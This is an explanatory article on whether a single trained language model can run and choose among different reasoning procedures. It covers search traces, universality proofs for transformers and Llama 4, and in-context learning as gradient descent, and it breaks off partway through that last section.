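# Whether a single learned policy can simulate different reasoning procedures

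## What it means for one policy to run several procedures

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and these normally stay fixed during use. People use a single network to add figures, prove theorems, debug software and plan journeys, tasks for which a programmer would write quite different programs. Researchers disagree about whether the network runs different programs for these tasks or does something looser that only looks that way from outside.

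A policy is a trained network viewed as a rule for choosing the next output or action based on everything it has read so far. A reasoning procedure is a reusable sequence of operations for solving a class of problems, such as long division. The question is whether one policy can carry out several reasoning procedures, and choose among them, without a separate controller, meaning a program or second model that decides which step or strategy comes next.

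### Forward passes and written reasoning

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer an operation called attention lets every position draw in information from earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result. One run through the stack is a forward pass, and it yields one prediction of the next token. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, write the quantity that training minimises as

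$$\mathcal{L}_\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_{t+1} \mid y_{\le t})\right]$$

where θ stands for the weights and the y's for the tokens. The loss is large wherever the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next.

In autoregressive decoding, software generates a sequence of tokens by repeatedly picking a token from the network's prediction, appending it to the input and running the network again. This software is outside the policy, but it doesn't count as a controller because it does the same thing for every task and doesn't select the line of reasoning. The context is whatever the network can read when it produces its next token, including its own earlier output.

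The context can change what the network does even though its weights stay the same. A capable model given the pairs 3 → 7, 5 → 11 and 10 → 21, followed by "4 →", will most likely write 9. This is in-context learning, which means improving at a task from examples in the context alone.

A model can also write intermediate reasoning before its answer and read it back, which is called a chain of thought. Xiang and colleagues give the example of evaluating (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. The expression simplifies to 1, but they found that GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time never gave that value when they answered immediately. When told to think step by step, models wrote out the factoring of the numerator and denominator, cancelled, and arrived at 1. Those models are now old, but the explanation Xiang and colleagues favour doesn't depend on them. A model has a fixed number of layers,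 so a single forward pass can only do a limited number of operations in sequence. Once an intermediate result is in the context, the next pass can start from it, and total computation grows with the length of the text.

### One puzzle, two searches

In the game of 24, a player has to reach 24 from four given numbers, using each exactly once, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, two answers are (7 − 8/8) × 4 and 7 × 8 − 4 × 8.

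One systematic way to look for an answer is to treat the numbers still available as a state. A move combines two of them and puts the result back, so four numbers become three, then two, then one. From 4, 7, 8, 8 there are 22 different first moves, counting both orders of subtraction and division, and each resulting state allows up to 18 more. Depth-first search follows one line of moves to its end before going back to try another. Breadth-first search looks at all the states one move away, then all those two moves away, and so on.

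Suppose an ordinary program runs the search and calls a language model only for suggestions. The program keeps a list of states it has found but not yet explored. It takes a state off the list, asks the model for promising moves from it, and adds the resulting states to the end of the list. If the program starts from {4, 7, 8, 8} and the model suggests 7 × 8 = 56, 8 / 8 = 1 and 8 + 8 = 16, the list then holds {4, 8, 56}, {1, 4, 7} and {4, 7, 16}.

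If the program always takes the newest entry, the search is depth-first. It explores {4, 7, 16}, and the model generates the moves 16 − 4 = 12 and 4 + 7 = 11. Neither resulting pair, {7, 12} or {11, 16}, can make 24, so the program drops them and takes {1, 4, 7} next. The model then generates 7 − 1 = 6, which leaves {4, 6}, and 4 × 6 = 24. If the program always takes the oldest entry, the search is breadth-first. It gets the model's moves for all three three-number states before examining any pair. The first pair it examines is {32, 56}, which comes from computing 4 × 8 in {4, 8, 56}. Since 56 − 32 = 24, this search ends with the other answer.

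The model can give identical replies to identical requests in both runs. One line of the program, which the model has no access to, determines whether the search is depth-first or breadth-first. Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, has roughly this structure.

Now take the program away and let one model write the entire search into its own context. The two searches might look like this:

```
Depth-first
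4 7 8 8:  8 + 8 = 16, left 4 7 16
  4 7 16:  4 + 7 = 11, left 11 16. No 24. Back to 4 7 16
  4 7 16:  16 - 4 = 12, left 7 12. No 24. Back to 4 7 8 8
4 7 8 8:  8 / 8 = 1, left 1 4 7
  1 4 7:  7 - 1 = 6, left 4 6. 4 x 6 = 24. Found

Breadth-first
Three left:  4 8 56 | 1 4 7 | 4 7 16
Two left:    32 56 | 4 7 | 3 7 | 4 6 | 7 12 | 11 16
One left:    56 - 32 = 24. Found
```

Text of this kind, with dead ends and returns to earlier states, is a search trace. The list of open states now exists only as tokens. When the depth-first trace goes back to 4 7 8 8, the network has to find those four numbers in the earlier text, copy them correctly, including both 8s, and propose a move that it hasn't already written down. A conventional program does this bookkeeping perfectly, while a network's accuracy is limited by its training.

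A search trace is also a different thing from a worked solution. "8/8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24" is a perfectly good chain of thought, but it contains nothing about how anyone came to try 8/8. Xiang and colleagues argue that this matters a great deal for hard problems, because textbooks print solutions and leave out the exploration behind them. They write the real process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

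where q is the question, the s's are the printed steps, a is the answer, and the z's are the thoughts that never reach the page. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution takes a few sentences and no special knowledge, yet only a handful of the 600-odd contestants found it, after a good deal of geometric experiment. A model that has learned to imitate printed solutions has had little chance to learn the experimenting.

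### Where a procedure can run

A search can run in a program around the model or in the text that the model generates. It could also run inside a single forward pass. Suppose a model is given "4, 7, 8, 8" and replies with (7 − 8/8) × 4, showing no working. Much of the solution is already fixed once it has produced "(7 −", and the computation that picked those tokens took place in the network's layers. That computation might have been a compressed search, but it might equally have been recall of a puzzle from the training data, or a rough sense that a 4 needs a 6 to make 24. An experimenter can't tell which from the answer alone and has to examine the network's internal activations.

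These places overlap in practice. Even when a model writes out its search, a forward pass picks each move, and the program in the earlier version relied on forward passes for all its suggestions. The cases differ in which part of the system sets the order of the steps and holds the intermediate results. Generated text is the easiest of the three to misread, because a model could in principle compute the answer in its layers and then write a plausible search around it. A trace that looks like depth-first search is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the search took place in the text.

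### Three claims of increasing strength

People who say that a network "can" run a procedure may mean any of three things.

1. Existence: some setting of the weights, or some prompt given to a suitable network, makes the network run the procedure.
2. Instruction: a network that has come out of actual training runs the procedure when someone tells it to.
3. Selection: a trained network chooses a suitable procedure from the problem itself and runs it correctly, with nobody naming it.

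A proof of the existence claim for the puzzle would give weights with which a transformer writes a correct depth-first trace for any four numbers. Theorists have proved far more general results, some covering every algorithm. Testing the instruction claim means telling a real model to search depth-first, with a stated order of moves, and checking its text line by line. A correct final answer wouldn't be enough, since the model could have reached it some other way.

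The selection claim needs evidence from more than one kind of problem. Given only the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8 and the target 24, a model might search forward, or it might work backwards (24 is 4 × 6, so try to make 6 from 7, 8 and 8). Asked for the shortest way out of a maze, it should do something closer to breadth-first search, which is guaranteed to find a shortest path when all steps are the same length. If the model used the same procedure for both problems, its results would not support the claim, however often it succeeded.

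The order of strength is a little rough. A model might search well on its own but follow someone else's written search poorly, in which case selection would hold for that procedure and instruction would fail. But the gap between existence and the other two is wide and easy to overlook. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) treats what an architecture can represent and what training selects as separate questions with separate mathematics. A proof that good weights exist is no reason to think that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, will find them. The literature on chain of thought has the same gap. Xiang and colleagues note that, in theory, a transformer with a chain of thought may be able to compute anything computable, given assumptions such as infinite memory, while the models of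 early 2025 could reliably solve only problems of limited complexity.

### Origins

The idea of one fixed mechanism that runs any procedure supplied to it as data goes back to Turing's *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and a tape on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. Turing showed how to encode any such table as a string of instructions, each with five parts: the machine's current internal state, the symbol it is reading, the symbol to write instead, the direction to move, and the next state. He then gave the full table for a universal machine, which starts with another machine's string on its tape and computes the same sequence that machine would. At every step, the universal machine finds the instruction that matches the other machine's latest situation and writes out the full next situation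 at the end of the tape. A language model that writes a search into its context, state after state, works in a similar way, though its context is limited and its steps can go wrong. Turing also mentioned, but set aside, "choice machines", which stop at ambiguous points until an external operator makes a choice.

Half a century later, in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) asked how a neural network could follow explicit rules. (Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units.) He distinguished a person's intuitive processor, which handles skilled performance such as fluent speech, from their "conscious rule interpreter", which follows verbal instructions one at a time. In his account, the interpreter can be idealised as universal because a person can in principle carry out any step-by-step procedure put into words.

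Smolensky proposed that the same network can both follow explicit rules and go straight from input to output. Once a network can process language, it can store sentences as patterns of activity, including rules of the form "if this condition holds, do that". Its memory retrieves a whole pattern from a part of it, so when the situation matches a rule's condition, the network recovers the complete rule, interprets the action and carries it out. The new situation then calls up another rule. An earlier version of the argument, *On the Connectionist Reduction of Conscious Rule Interpretation* (1987), compares this to having an external instructor present the rule again. The network retrieves the rule that matches best, without a separate module to choose it, and can retrieve a rule even when no match is very good. With practice, the network learns to go straight from input to output and stops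 using the slower rule-following.

Today this reads like a description of a language model following its prompt. But in 1988 Smolensky said that representing and interpreting verbal instructions in such networks was very difficult and that nobody could yet do it.

A more mathematical line of work dealt with learning procedures. Usually, a learning algorithm outside a neural network adjusts the network's weights. In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that a recurrent network, one that feeds its own signals back into itself, can approximate such an algorithm without changing its weights. A learning rule is a function that takes the old weight, the current signals and the error, and returns a new weight. A network can approximate that function and keep the "weight" as a signal circulating in a loop, while its real weights encode the rule for updating it. Cotter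 and Conwell converted a standard network trained by backpropagation, the usual way of computing weight adjustments from errors, into a fixed-weight system of this kind. *Computing by Means of Physics-Based Optical Neural Networks* (2010) describes the general theorem as an existence proof, and the theorem supports only the existence claim described above.

*Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* and *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (both by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) tested whether training could find such weights. They trained recurrent networks on many different functions in turn, so a network could do well only by working out each new function from the examples as they arrived. One family of functions consisted of the sixteen Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND and XOR. At each step the network received two inputs and the correct answer for the previous pair.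 Of the designs tried, only the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gated cells for holding information over long stretches, succeeded on every family. After training ended and the weights were frozen, its error jumped whenever the function changed and fell again within about ten steps.

Younger and colleagues then found that the Boolean network's memory cells represented each of the sixteen functions with its own four-neuron binary code. Training had drawn from those functions 100 times and very probably covered them all, so the network may have been identifying a familiar function rather than learning a new one. That explanation doesn't work for the larger network they trained on quadratic functions, whose coefficients vary continuously and so can't all have appeared in training. This network needed about 35 examples per function, and its memory cells held continuous values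 and a signal that shrank as it processed more examples. Younger and colleagues believed that the network used this signal to give early errors more influence and so learn faster.

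## The view that a fixed network can run any procedure its prompt describes

On this view, a language model can run whatever procedure its prompt describes, much as Turing's universal machine runs the program on its tape. The model's weights stay fixed, and it needs neither prior training on that procedure nor a separate controller to steer it. The case for this view rests mostly on mathematical proofs. Some concern networks with hand-chosen weights, but since 2024 others have covered language models that companies trained and released.

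### A transformer that works as a small computer

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) designed a transformer that executes programs written with a single instruction, SUBLEQ ("subtract and branch if less than or equal to zero"). SUBLEQ(a, b, c) subtracts the number at memory address a from the number at address b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the machine jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it goes on to the next instruction.

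With unlimited memory, one instruction is enough for any program. For example, addition takes two subtractions. Suppose address x holds 3, y holds 4, and a spare address z holds 0. Subtracting x from z leaves −3 at z, and subtracting z from y then leaves 4 − (−3) = 7 at y.

The network's input is a row of columns, each a list of numbers. Some columns hold the program, some hold the memory, and a few serve as a scratchpad for work in progress. The scratchpad includes a program counter, which is the address of the current instruction. Each column carries its own address as a list of +1s and −1s, so with 1,024 columns an address has ten entries. To compare two addresses, the network multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. An address scores 10 against itself and at most 8 against any other. Attention converts these scores into weights using softmax, a function that gives each column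 a share proportional to e raised to its score. If the designer multiplies all the scores by a large constant, nearly all the weight goes to the column with the matching address, so attention retrieves almost only that column's contents.

One run through the layers executes one instruction. The network fetches the instruction that the counter points to, fetches the two numbers, subtracts, writes the result back, checks its sign and updates the counter. This takes nine layers, each with two attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel). A loop then feeds the network's whole output back in as its next input. A longer program needs more passes through the loop but no more layers. Giannou and colleagues also describe a more flexible instruction that applies a chosen function instead of subtracting. With it, thirteen layers are enough to approximately invert matrices or to train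 a small neural network inside the big one.

Later constructions are leaner or simpler. *ALTA* (2024) gives a transformer that executes one SUBLEQ instruction every three layers and also allows programs that rewrite their own instructions. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) uses a plain 23-layer network without attention. This kind of universality therefore isn't limited to transformers, since a loop, a memory and a network that can look things up are enough.

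This design differs from a language model in two big ways. The loop feeds every column back in full, whereas a language model passes only a token from one step to the next. Theorists also chose the weights instead of training them, and Giannou and colleagues warn that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

### One network for every computable function

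The first difference disappears in a theorem by Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*. Their transformer uses ordinary autoregressive decoding and writes a chain of thought. They prove that there is a single transformer Γ of finite size such that, for every computable function φ, there is a prompt π that makes Γ compute φ on every input x:

$$\text{readout}(\text{generate}_\Gamma(\pi_\varphi \cdot \text{tokenize}(x))) = \varphi(x)$$

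Here "tokenize" turns the input into tokens, and "readout" picks the answer out of the chain of thought.

The network is chosen before the function, so it can't have memorised every function, since there are infinitely many. Each function's prompt is then chosen before the input, which means it can't contain a list of answers. The two conversion steps can't be computing every function themselves, because they run in time proportional to the length of what they convert, and many functions take far longer than that to compute.

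The prompt is a program for a machine that Qiu and colleagues devised. Turing machines can have any number of internal states, which makes them awkward to write down in a fixed alphabet. The new machine has two tapes of 0s and 1s and only seven kinds of instruction: halt, move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump to a given line if the current cell is 0, and jump if it is 1. A program that checks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s could be two copies of a short loop, one for "even so far" and one for "odd so far", with a jump from one to the other at each 1. Γ runs the program, records every step in its chain of thought, and recovers the machine's state from this record when needed.

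The proof assumes an idealised network in which attention puts all its weight on the top score, every calculation is exact, and the context can grow without limit. The numbers inside the network also need more digits as the computation gets longer, though only in proportion to the logarithm of its length.

### Prompts that carry an algorithm's parameters

Both of these networks run a program in many small steps. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, study what a prompt can make a network do in just two attention layers, with no loop and no written reasoning. They consider algorithms that a single attention head could carry out with the right weights, including one step of gradient descent, linear regression, and ridge regression, which fits a line while penalising large coefficients. They prove that one frozen pair of layers can imitate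 any such head as accurately as desired if the prompt contains the head's weights as numbers.

The difficulty is multiplication. Normally a network multiplies its input by its own weights. Here it has to multiply one part of the input, the data x, by another part, the borrowed weights w. The construction turns this multiplication into a choice among ready-made answers. It lays out evenly spaced values L₀, L₁, L₂ and so on, and gives value number k the attention score

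$$\beta\,\bigl(2k\,w^\top x - k(L_k + L_0)\bigr)$$

where β is a large constant. This score is highest for the value closest to the true product wᵀx.

Suppose the values are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the true product is 2.9. Leaving out β, the scores are 0, 4.8, 7.6, 8.4 and 7.2, so 3 scores highest, by 0.8. According to a bound that Hu and colleagues use, a β of about 10.4 brings the attention weights to within a thousandth of putting all the weight on 3. The head then outputs almost exactly 3, and a finer grid would bring the output closer to 2.9. The gap between the scores thus forces the network to do the intended calculation rather than another that its weights might allow. Groups of heads in the first layer use this method to rebuild the intermediate quantities that the target head would have computed, and the second layer combines them. Changing the weights in the prompt makes the same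 network carry out a different algorithm.

However, this is a prompt in an unusual sense: it consists of hand-made vectors rather than words, and it grows in proportion to the number of weights it carries. Hu and colleagues also ran experiments, which are less convincing than the proof. They trained one attention layer on a mixture of three regression methods, froze it, and compared it with three layers each trained for one method. On synthetic data, the frozen layer had a slightly lower error for linear regression (0.120 against 0.147) and for lasso, a method that favours coefficients of exactly zero (0.059 against 0.068). For ridge regression, its error was about eighteen times as large (0.071 against 0.004).

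More importantly, the prompt in these tests contained the regression coefficients. The purpose of regression is to find those coefficients, so most of the work was done outside the network. In a further test on house prices, a second network supplied an approximate encoding of the coefficients, and ridge regression again performed worst, with an error of 0.025 against 0.013. Whether trained transformers work out coefficients themselves, perhaps by something like gradient descent, is a separate question.

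### A proof about a model in ordinary use

All three results are about networks designed or trained specifically for them. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) instead studied Llama 4, an open-weight model that Meta trained for general use. They took a very simple model of computation known to be universal and checked that Llama 4 could carry out every rule in it.

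That model of computation is the Lag system, which the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963. A Lag system keeps a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first few symbols, finds the rule that matches them, appends the rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol. A tiny example has two symbols and four rules: aa → b, ab → a, ba → b and bb → a. Starting from aab, it runs like this:

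```
aab    reads aa, appends b, deletes the first a
abb    reads ab, appends a, deletes the first a
bba    reads bb, appends a, deletes the first b
baa    reads ba, appends b, deletes the first b
aab
```

After four steps the string is aab again, so the system loops forever. These four rules compute nothing interesting, but larger sets can compute a lot because the string acts as a rotating memory. Each symbol comes to the front, the matching rule may change it, and it moves to the back.

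In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) gave a recipe for turning any Turing machine into a Lag system that reads two symbols at a time. Each symbol in the Lag system is a triple containing the content of one tape cell, the machine's internal state if the machine is at that cell (and a blank if it isn't), and a marker that helps to move the machine left or right. The Lag system's string therefore holds the machine's full configuration, so the machine's state doesn't have to be stored anywhere else.

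Lewandowski and colleagues apply this approach to a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 tape symbols. The resulting Lag system has 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. All but 14 of the rules append one symbol. The other 14 append two, which lets the string grow when the machine needs more tape.

They then gave each of the 249 symbols a two-token code and listed all the rules in a system prompt, a fixed text that precedes every input. They gave Llama 4 this prompt with every pair of symbols that has a rule. They ran the model at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should always give the same output. Llama 4 gave the right output, followed by a stop marker, in all 1,857 cases.

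A finite check can prove that Llama 4 matches the Lag system over any number of steps. The proof is by induction. Suppose that Llama 4's string matches the Lag system's after some number of steps. The next step depends only on the first two symbols. Llama 4 gave the correct output for that pair when tested and, because it is deterministic, will give the same output again. Both strings therefore receive the same addition and lose the same first symbol, so they still match. Since they match at the start, they match at every step. The Lag system simulates a universal Turing machine, so Llama 4 with this prompt can run any algorithm.

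An earlier version of the proof, in the 2024 paper by Schuurmans and colleagues, used Gemini 1.5 Pro and a somewhat larger Lag system. Google has since retired that model, so nobody can repeat the check. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore redid it with a model whose weights are public.

### Decoding from the front, and whether the loop is a controller

In ordinary decoding, a model reads the latest text and writes what comes next, while the Lag procedure reads from the front of the string and writes at the back. We can see the effect by treating the four toy rules as a miniature language model with a window of two symbols and starting again from aab. Ordinary decoding reads the last two symbols, ab, and appends a. It then reads ba and appends b, then reads ab again, and the string grows into aabababab and so on. The model and starting string are the same as before, but the result differs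 because the loop around the model has changed.

The proof depends on reading from the front. A finite window has only finitely many possible contents, so under ordinary decoding with deterministic output, the model must eventually return to an earlier window and repeat itself from then on. Such a system can't be universal. When the window instead moves along from the front, a string of any length can serve as memory.

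Schuurmans and colleagues present this as a natural generalisation of ordinary decoding, because the two coincide whenever the whole input fits in the window. They grant that it "might seem peculiar", since developers train models to predict the symbol that follows the window, and here the new symbol goes to the far end of the string. The difference is large in the Llama experiment, where the software gives the model only the system prompt and two symbols at a time, although the model could read far more.

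The software loop puts the system prompt and the next two symbols in front of the model, collects the reply up to the stop marker, appends it to the string and moves along by one symbol. It does the same thing whatever the symbols are and never picks a rule, a branch or a direction, so it isn't a controller, unlike the program that set the order of the search in the game of 24. Schuurmans and colleagues are also strict about this. They consider Schuurmans's own 2023 proof weaker because it used external parsers that took over part of the computation.

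Still, the loop makes the model's job much easier. Under the Lag procedure, the software always places the two relevant symbols right after the instructions, so the model never has to keep its place in a long text. It does have to when it writes out its own search, and one would expect a language model to make mistakes in doing so.

### What the computation costs

Universality proofs usually ignore how much computation a procedure needs, but this affects what a model can do in practice. The fixed depth of a forward pass rules out some very simple tasks if inputs can be any length. The standard example is parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Hahn that transformers can't compute parity without a chain of thought. With a chain of thought, the network can easily compute it by writing a running result after each digit. For the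 string 1011, it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, and each entry depends only on the previous entry and the new digit. Qiu and colleagues describe transformers that may write only a fixed number of steps as far from universal, and a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write.

A network may need fewer than a hundred layers to compute the result of a hundred-step procedure. Giannou and colleagues describe 2022 work by Liu and others on "shortcut solutions", which found that for certain families of step-by-step machines, a shallow network can learn to produce exactly the machine's result with fewer layers than the machine takes steps. So even perfectly correct outputs don't show that the network went through the steps.

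Qiu and colleagues show that if a Turing machine needs t steps, their transformer needs to write a number of steps proportional to t log t, or to t if the machine has two tapes. In theory, then, one universal network needs to write hardly more steps than a network designed for a single task. But a Turing machine's steps are tiny. An exhaustive search for the puzzle 4, 7, 8, 8 has at most 22 × 18 = 396 pairs of numbers to check. At 25 tokens a line, a model could write out the whole search in about 10,000 tokens. A Turing machine doing the same search would need many steps for each multiplication alone.

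The Lag construction needs far more steps. Each rule replaces the first symbol of a pair based on the second, so information passes easily from a symbol to its left-hand neighbour but never directly to the right. A full step in which the machine moves left along a string of n symbols takes 2n Lag steps. To move right, a signal has to travel left around the ring until it arrives from the other side. No symbol can record how far the signal has gone, so the construction uses two signals, and the second advances one place each time the first completes a circuit. Schuurmans and colleagues compare them to the second hand and the minute hand of a clock. Moving the marker one place to the right takes n(n − 1)² + n + 1 steps. For a string of 100 symbols, that is 980,201 calls to the language model, compared with 200 for a complete step to the left.

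These figures also show how much the proof depends on perfect accuracy. If the model made one mistake in a million calls, a single move to the right on that string would go wrong about 62% of the time. The proof avoids this problem because only 1,857 different calls ever occur, and the model has passed a test on each of them. An ordinary chain of thought lacks this protection because its context is new at every step, and only experiments can show how often models make mistakes under those conditions.

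### Random networks and the work that the encoding does

Lewandowski and colleagues found that untrained networks can pass the same test as Llama 4, which suggests that Llama 4 does not owe its universality to training. They took small networks with random weights and kept those weights fixed. Around each one they trained two helper networks, an encoder that turns each of the 249 symbols into a vector and a decoder that turns vectors back into symbols. They used no system prompt. Training adjusted the helpers until the random network gave the right output for all 1,857 rules.

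They did this with an attention network, a recurrent network and a third design that updates a simple linear network as it reads, trying 30 random starting points for each. With vectors of 64 numbers, every run succeeded within the limit of 20,000 training iterations, and some needed only about 1,000. They conclude that the ability to compute anything exists before training and doesn't depend on the data or the architecture.

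The natural objection is that the training has simply moved into the encoder. The helpers were trained on every rule used in the test, and their training continued until the system passed. By a rough count, the encoding has plenty of room for these rules. Naming one of 249 symbols takes about 8 bits, so the whole table of answers contains at most about 15,000 bits. The encoder's vectors contain 249 × 64 = 15,936 adjustable numbers, more than one for every bit in the table. Many of the rules also follow a common pattern, so the table's real content is smaller still.

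But the encoder can't do everything, because it handles one symbol at a time and each rule depends on two. The random network has to mix the two vectors so that, among the 1,857 pairs, those with different outputs stay distinguishable. This contribution is real but generic. One could test how much it matters by replacing the random network with something trivial, such as adding the two vectors and applying a fixed curve to each entry, and then trying to learn an encoding again. If the trivial version also passed, the encoder would account for most of the result.

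The theorem still holds. A finite encoder that translates symbols one by one can't carry out an unlimited computation by itself, so the combined system is universal. But the experiment doesn't support the broader idea that training adds nothing to what a network can compute, because other parts of the system were trained, though not the network in the middle.

Llama 4's system prompt raises the same issue in a milder form. It contains the whole rule table, and Lewandowski and colleagues found its wording by automated trial and error, with feedback about the rules the model got wrong. That is legitimate for a proof that needs only one working prompt, but it gives little idea of how well Llama 4 would follow some other table at the first attempt. Llama 4's own training gave it the ability to look up an entry in a written table and copy out the answer, which the random networks don't have.

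### From capacity to behaviour

Researchers have published many examples of language models failing at planning, logic or mathematics. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that these failures can't come from an inherent computational limit, because the models are universal computers. They conclude that the models fail because nobody has found the right prompt, since a suitable prompt exists for every computable behaviour.

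The argument proves too much, because it applies equally to an ordinary lookup table. A table with 1,857 entries, which is a few dozen kilobytes of data and no neural network, would pass the same test without error. With the same loop around it, the table would be exactly as universal as Llama 4. If it failed to plan a journey, nobody would conclude that the prompt was at fault. This kind of universality comes from combining a loop, unlimited memory and reliable lookup, so it can't explain anything Llama 4 does that a lookup table doesn't.

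The failures also happened under ordinary decoding, with the problem stated in plain language. The proof doesn't cover an English instruction such as "search depth-first". To make the system in the proof run a depth-first search, someone would have to write the search as input for a 15-state universal Turing machine, translate that into a string of coded symbols, and wait through an enormous number of calls.

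There are also provable limits on what a prompt can do to a given network. Suppose an attention head is reading two tokens i and j from the user's problem. The ratio of the weights it gives them is

$$\frac{\text{weight}(i)}{\text{weight}(j)} = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i}}{e^{\,q \cdot k_j}}$$

where q is a vector for the token that is doing the reading and the k's are vectors for the tokens it reads. The tokens of the prompt don't appear in this ratio. In the first layer, q and the k's depend only on the tokens themselves, their positions and the fixed weights. So a prompt placed before the problem can draw attention to itself and add something to the head's output, but it can't make the head prefer j to i if it preferred i before, positions aside. Later layers leave more room, because by then the problem's own vectors contain information from the prompt. In the extreme case of a network whose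 weights are all zero, no prompt has any effect at all.

Giannou et al. and Qiu et al. get round this limit by designing the heads they need from the start. Hu et al. instead put the borrowed weights into the same columns as the data, so the prompt changes the data vectors themselves, which a text prompt in front of a question can't do. Each theorem therefore shows a lot about what a suitable network can do, but rather little about any given network.

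Lewandowski and colleagues respond to much of this by distinguishing what a network can compute from its "programmability", meaning how easily someone can find a prompt that produces the behaviour they want. In their view, training improves programmability without changing what the network can compute. Training on human text lets people program the network in ordinary language. Further training on instructions reduces the prompt-writing left to users, and reinforcement learning teaches reasoning models to search for better prompts in their own chains of thought. They accept that a required prompt may be long and have little structure, which makes it hard to find, and that computational complexity limits what anyone can get out of a model in practice.

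The distinction between universality and programmability is sensible, but it means the universality result shows much less than it seemed to. People who doubt that language models can plan usually mean that models don't plan reliably when asked to, not that no prompt could make one simulate a planner. That is a claim about programmability, and the theorem puts no limit on how long the right prompt is or how hard it is to find.

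All of these proofs support the existence claim. The Llama 4 result goes furthest because it concerns a model that nobody designed for the purpose. It also supports a narrow version of the instruction claim, since the model followed 1,857 written rules exactly, one at a time. None of the proofs addresses selection, because in every case a person chose the procedure and wrote it into the input. Giannou and colleagues offer only a hypothesis about how selection might happen. Trained models may contain internal subroutines of their own, and examples or instructions in the context may call one up the way a program calls a function.

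## The view that training stores several learning algorithms and the context selects one

On this view, a trained network's weights hold a limited stock of procedures, and the data in the context determine which of them it applies, so the network doesn't run whatever its prompt describes. The internal subroutines that Giannou and colleagues suggested would be one version of this. The experiments behind this view give the network only data, unlike the prompt-emulation theorems. Most of them use small transformers trained on regression problems instead of text, because many such problems have a known best possible answer to compare with the network's predictions.

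### A test bed of regression problems

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, designed the setting that most later work has used. A program picks a random function f and some random inputs, and gives the network the sequence

$$x_1,\ f(x_1),\ x_2,\ f(x_2),\ \ldots,\ x_k,\ f(x_k),\ x_{\text{query}}$$

The network has to predict f(x_query). In the main experiment, each input is a list of 20 random numbers, and f multiplies them by 20 hidden coefficients w and adds up the products, so f(x) = wᵀx. Every new sequence has new coefficients, so the network can do well only by inferring them, or something equivalent, from the pairs it has just read.

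Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer from scratch on 32 million linear functions and no text. The natural comparison is least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. Least squares recovers the coefficients exactly from 20 noise-free pairs. The network's error after 20 pairs was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1, and it fell to 0.0006 after 40 pairs.

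Memorisation can't explain the network's low error. Even if the network had stored all 32 million coefficient vectors and picked the best one each time, its error would have been around 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 different vectors. Picking the best of those would give an error of about 0.5, but this network's error was about as low as the first one's. So the weights must encode some method for linear functions in general.

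Networks trained on other families of functions learned other methods. A network trained on functions in which only three of the 20 coefficients were nonzero did better than least squares and about as well as lasso. Networks trained on small decision trees could learn a new tree from 100 examples, where the standard tree-fitting algorithms did poorly. But each network was trained on only one family, so these experiments did not test whether a network can select among several methods.

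### Gradient descent inside attention layers

It isn't obvious how layers with fixed weights could fit a line to new data. One answer is that they carry out gradient descent on the examples. For N pairs, a single step of gradient descent changes the coefficients W by

$$\Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top$$

where η sets the size of the step. If W starts at zero, the prediction for a query x_q after one step is

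$$\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q)$$

This sum has the same form as attention. An attention head compares the query with each earlier input, weights the corresponding output by the result, and adds up the weighted outputs. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that one head can compute the sum exactly if it uses linear attention, a simplified version that keeps the raw comparison scores and omits the softmax.

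With two input-output pairs, (1, 1.2) and (2, 1.8), and η equal to 0.2, the products of input and output add up to 1 × 1.2 + 2 × 1.8 = 4.8. Multiplying by 0.2/2 gives a slope of 0.48. The layer also subtracts its new predictions from the stored outputs, which leaves (1, 0.72) and (2, 0.84). The next layer takes the same kind of step on these remainders and adds 0.24 to the slope, and a third adds 0.12. The slope goes from 0.48 to 0.72 to 0.84, approaching the least-squares answer of 0.96. The network's weights stay the same throughout, while the copy of the data passed from layer to layer changes.

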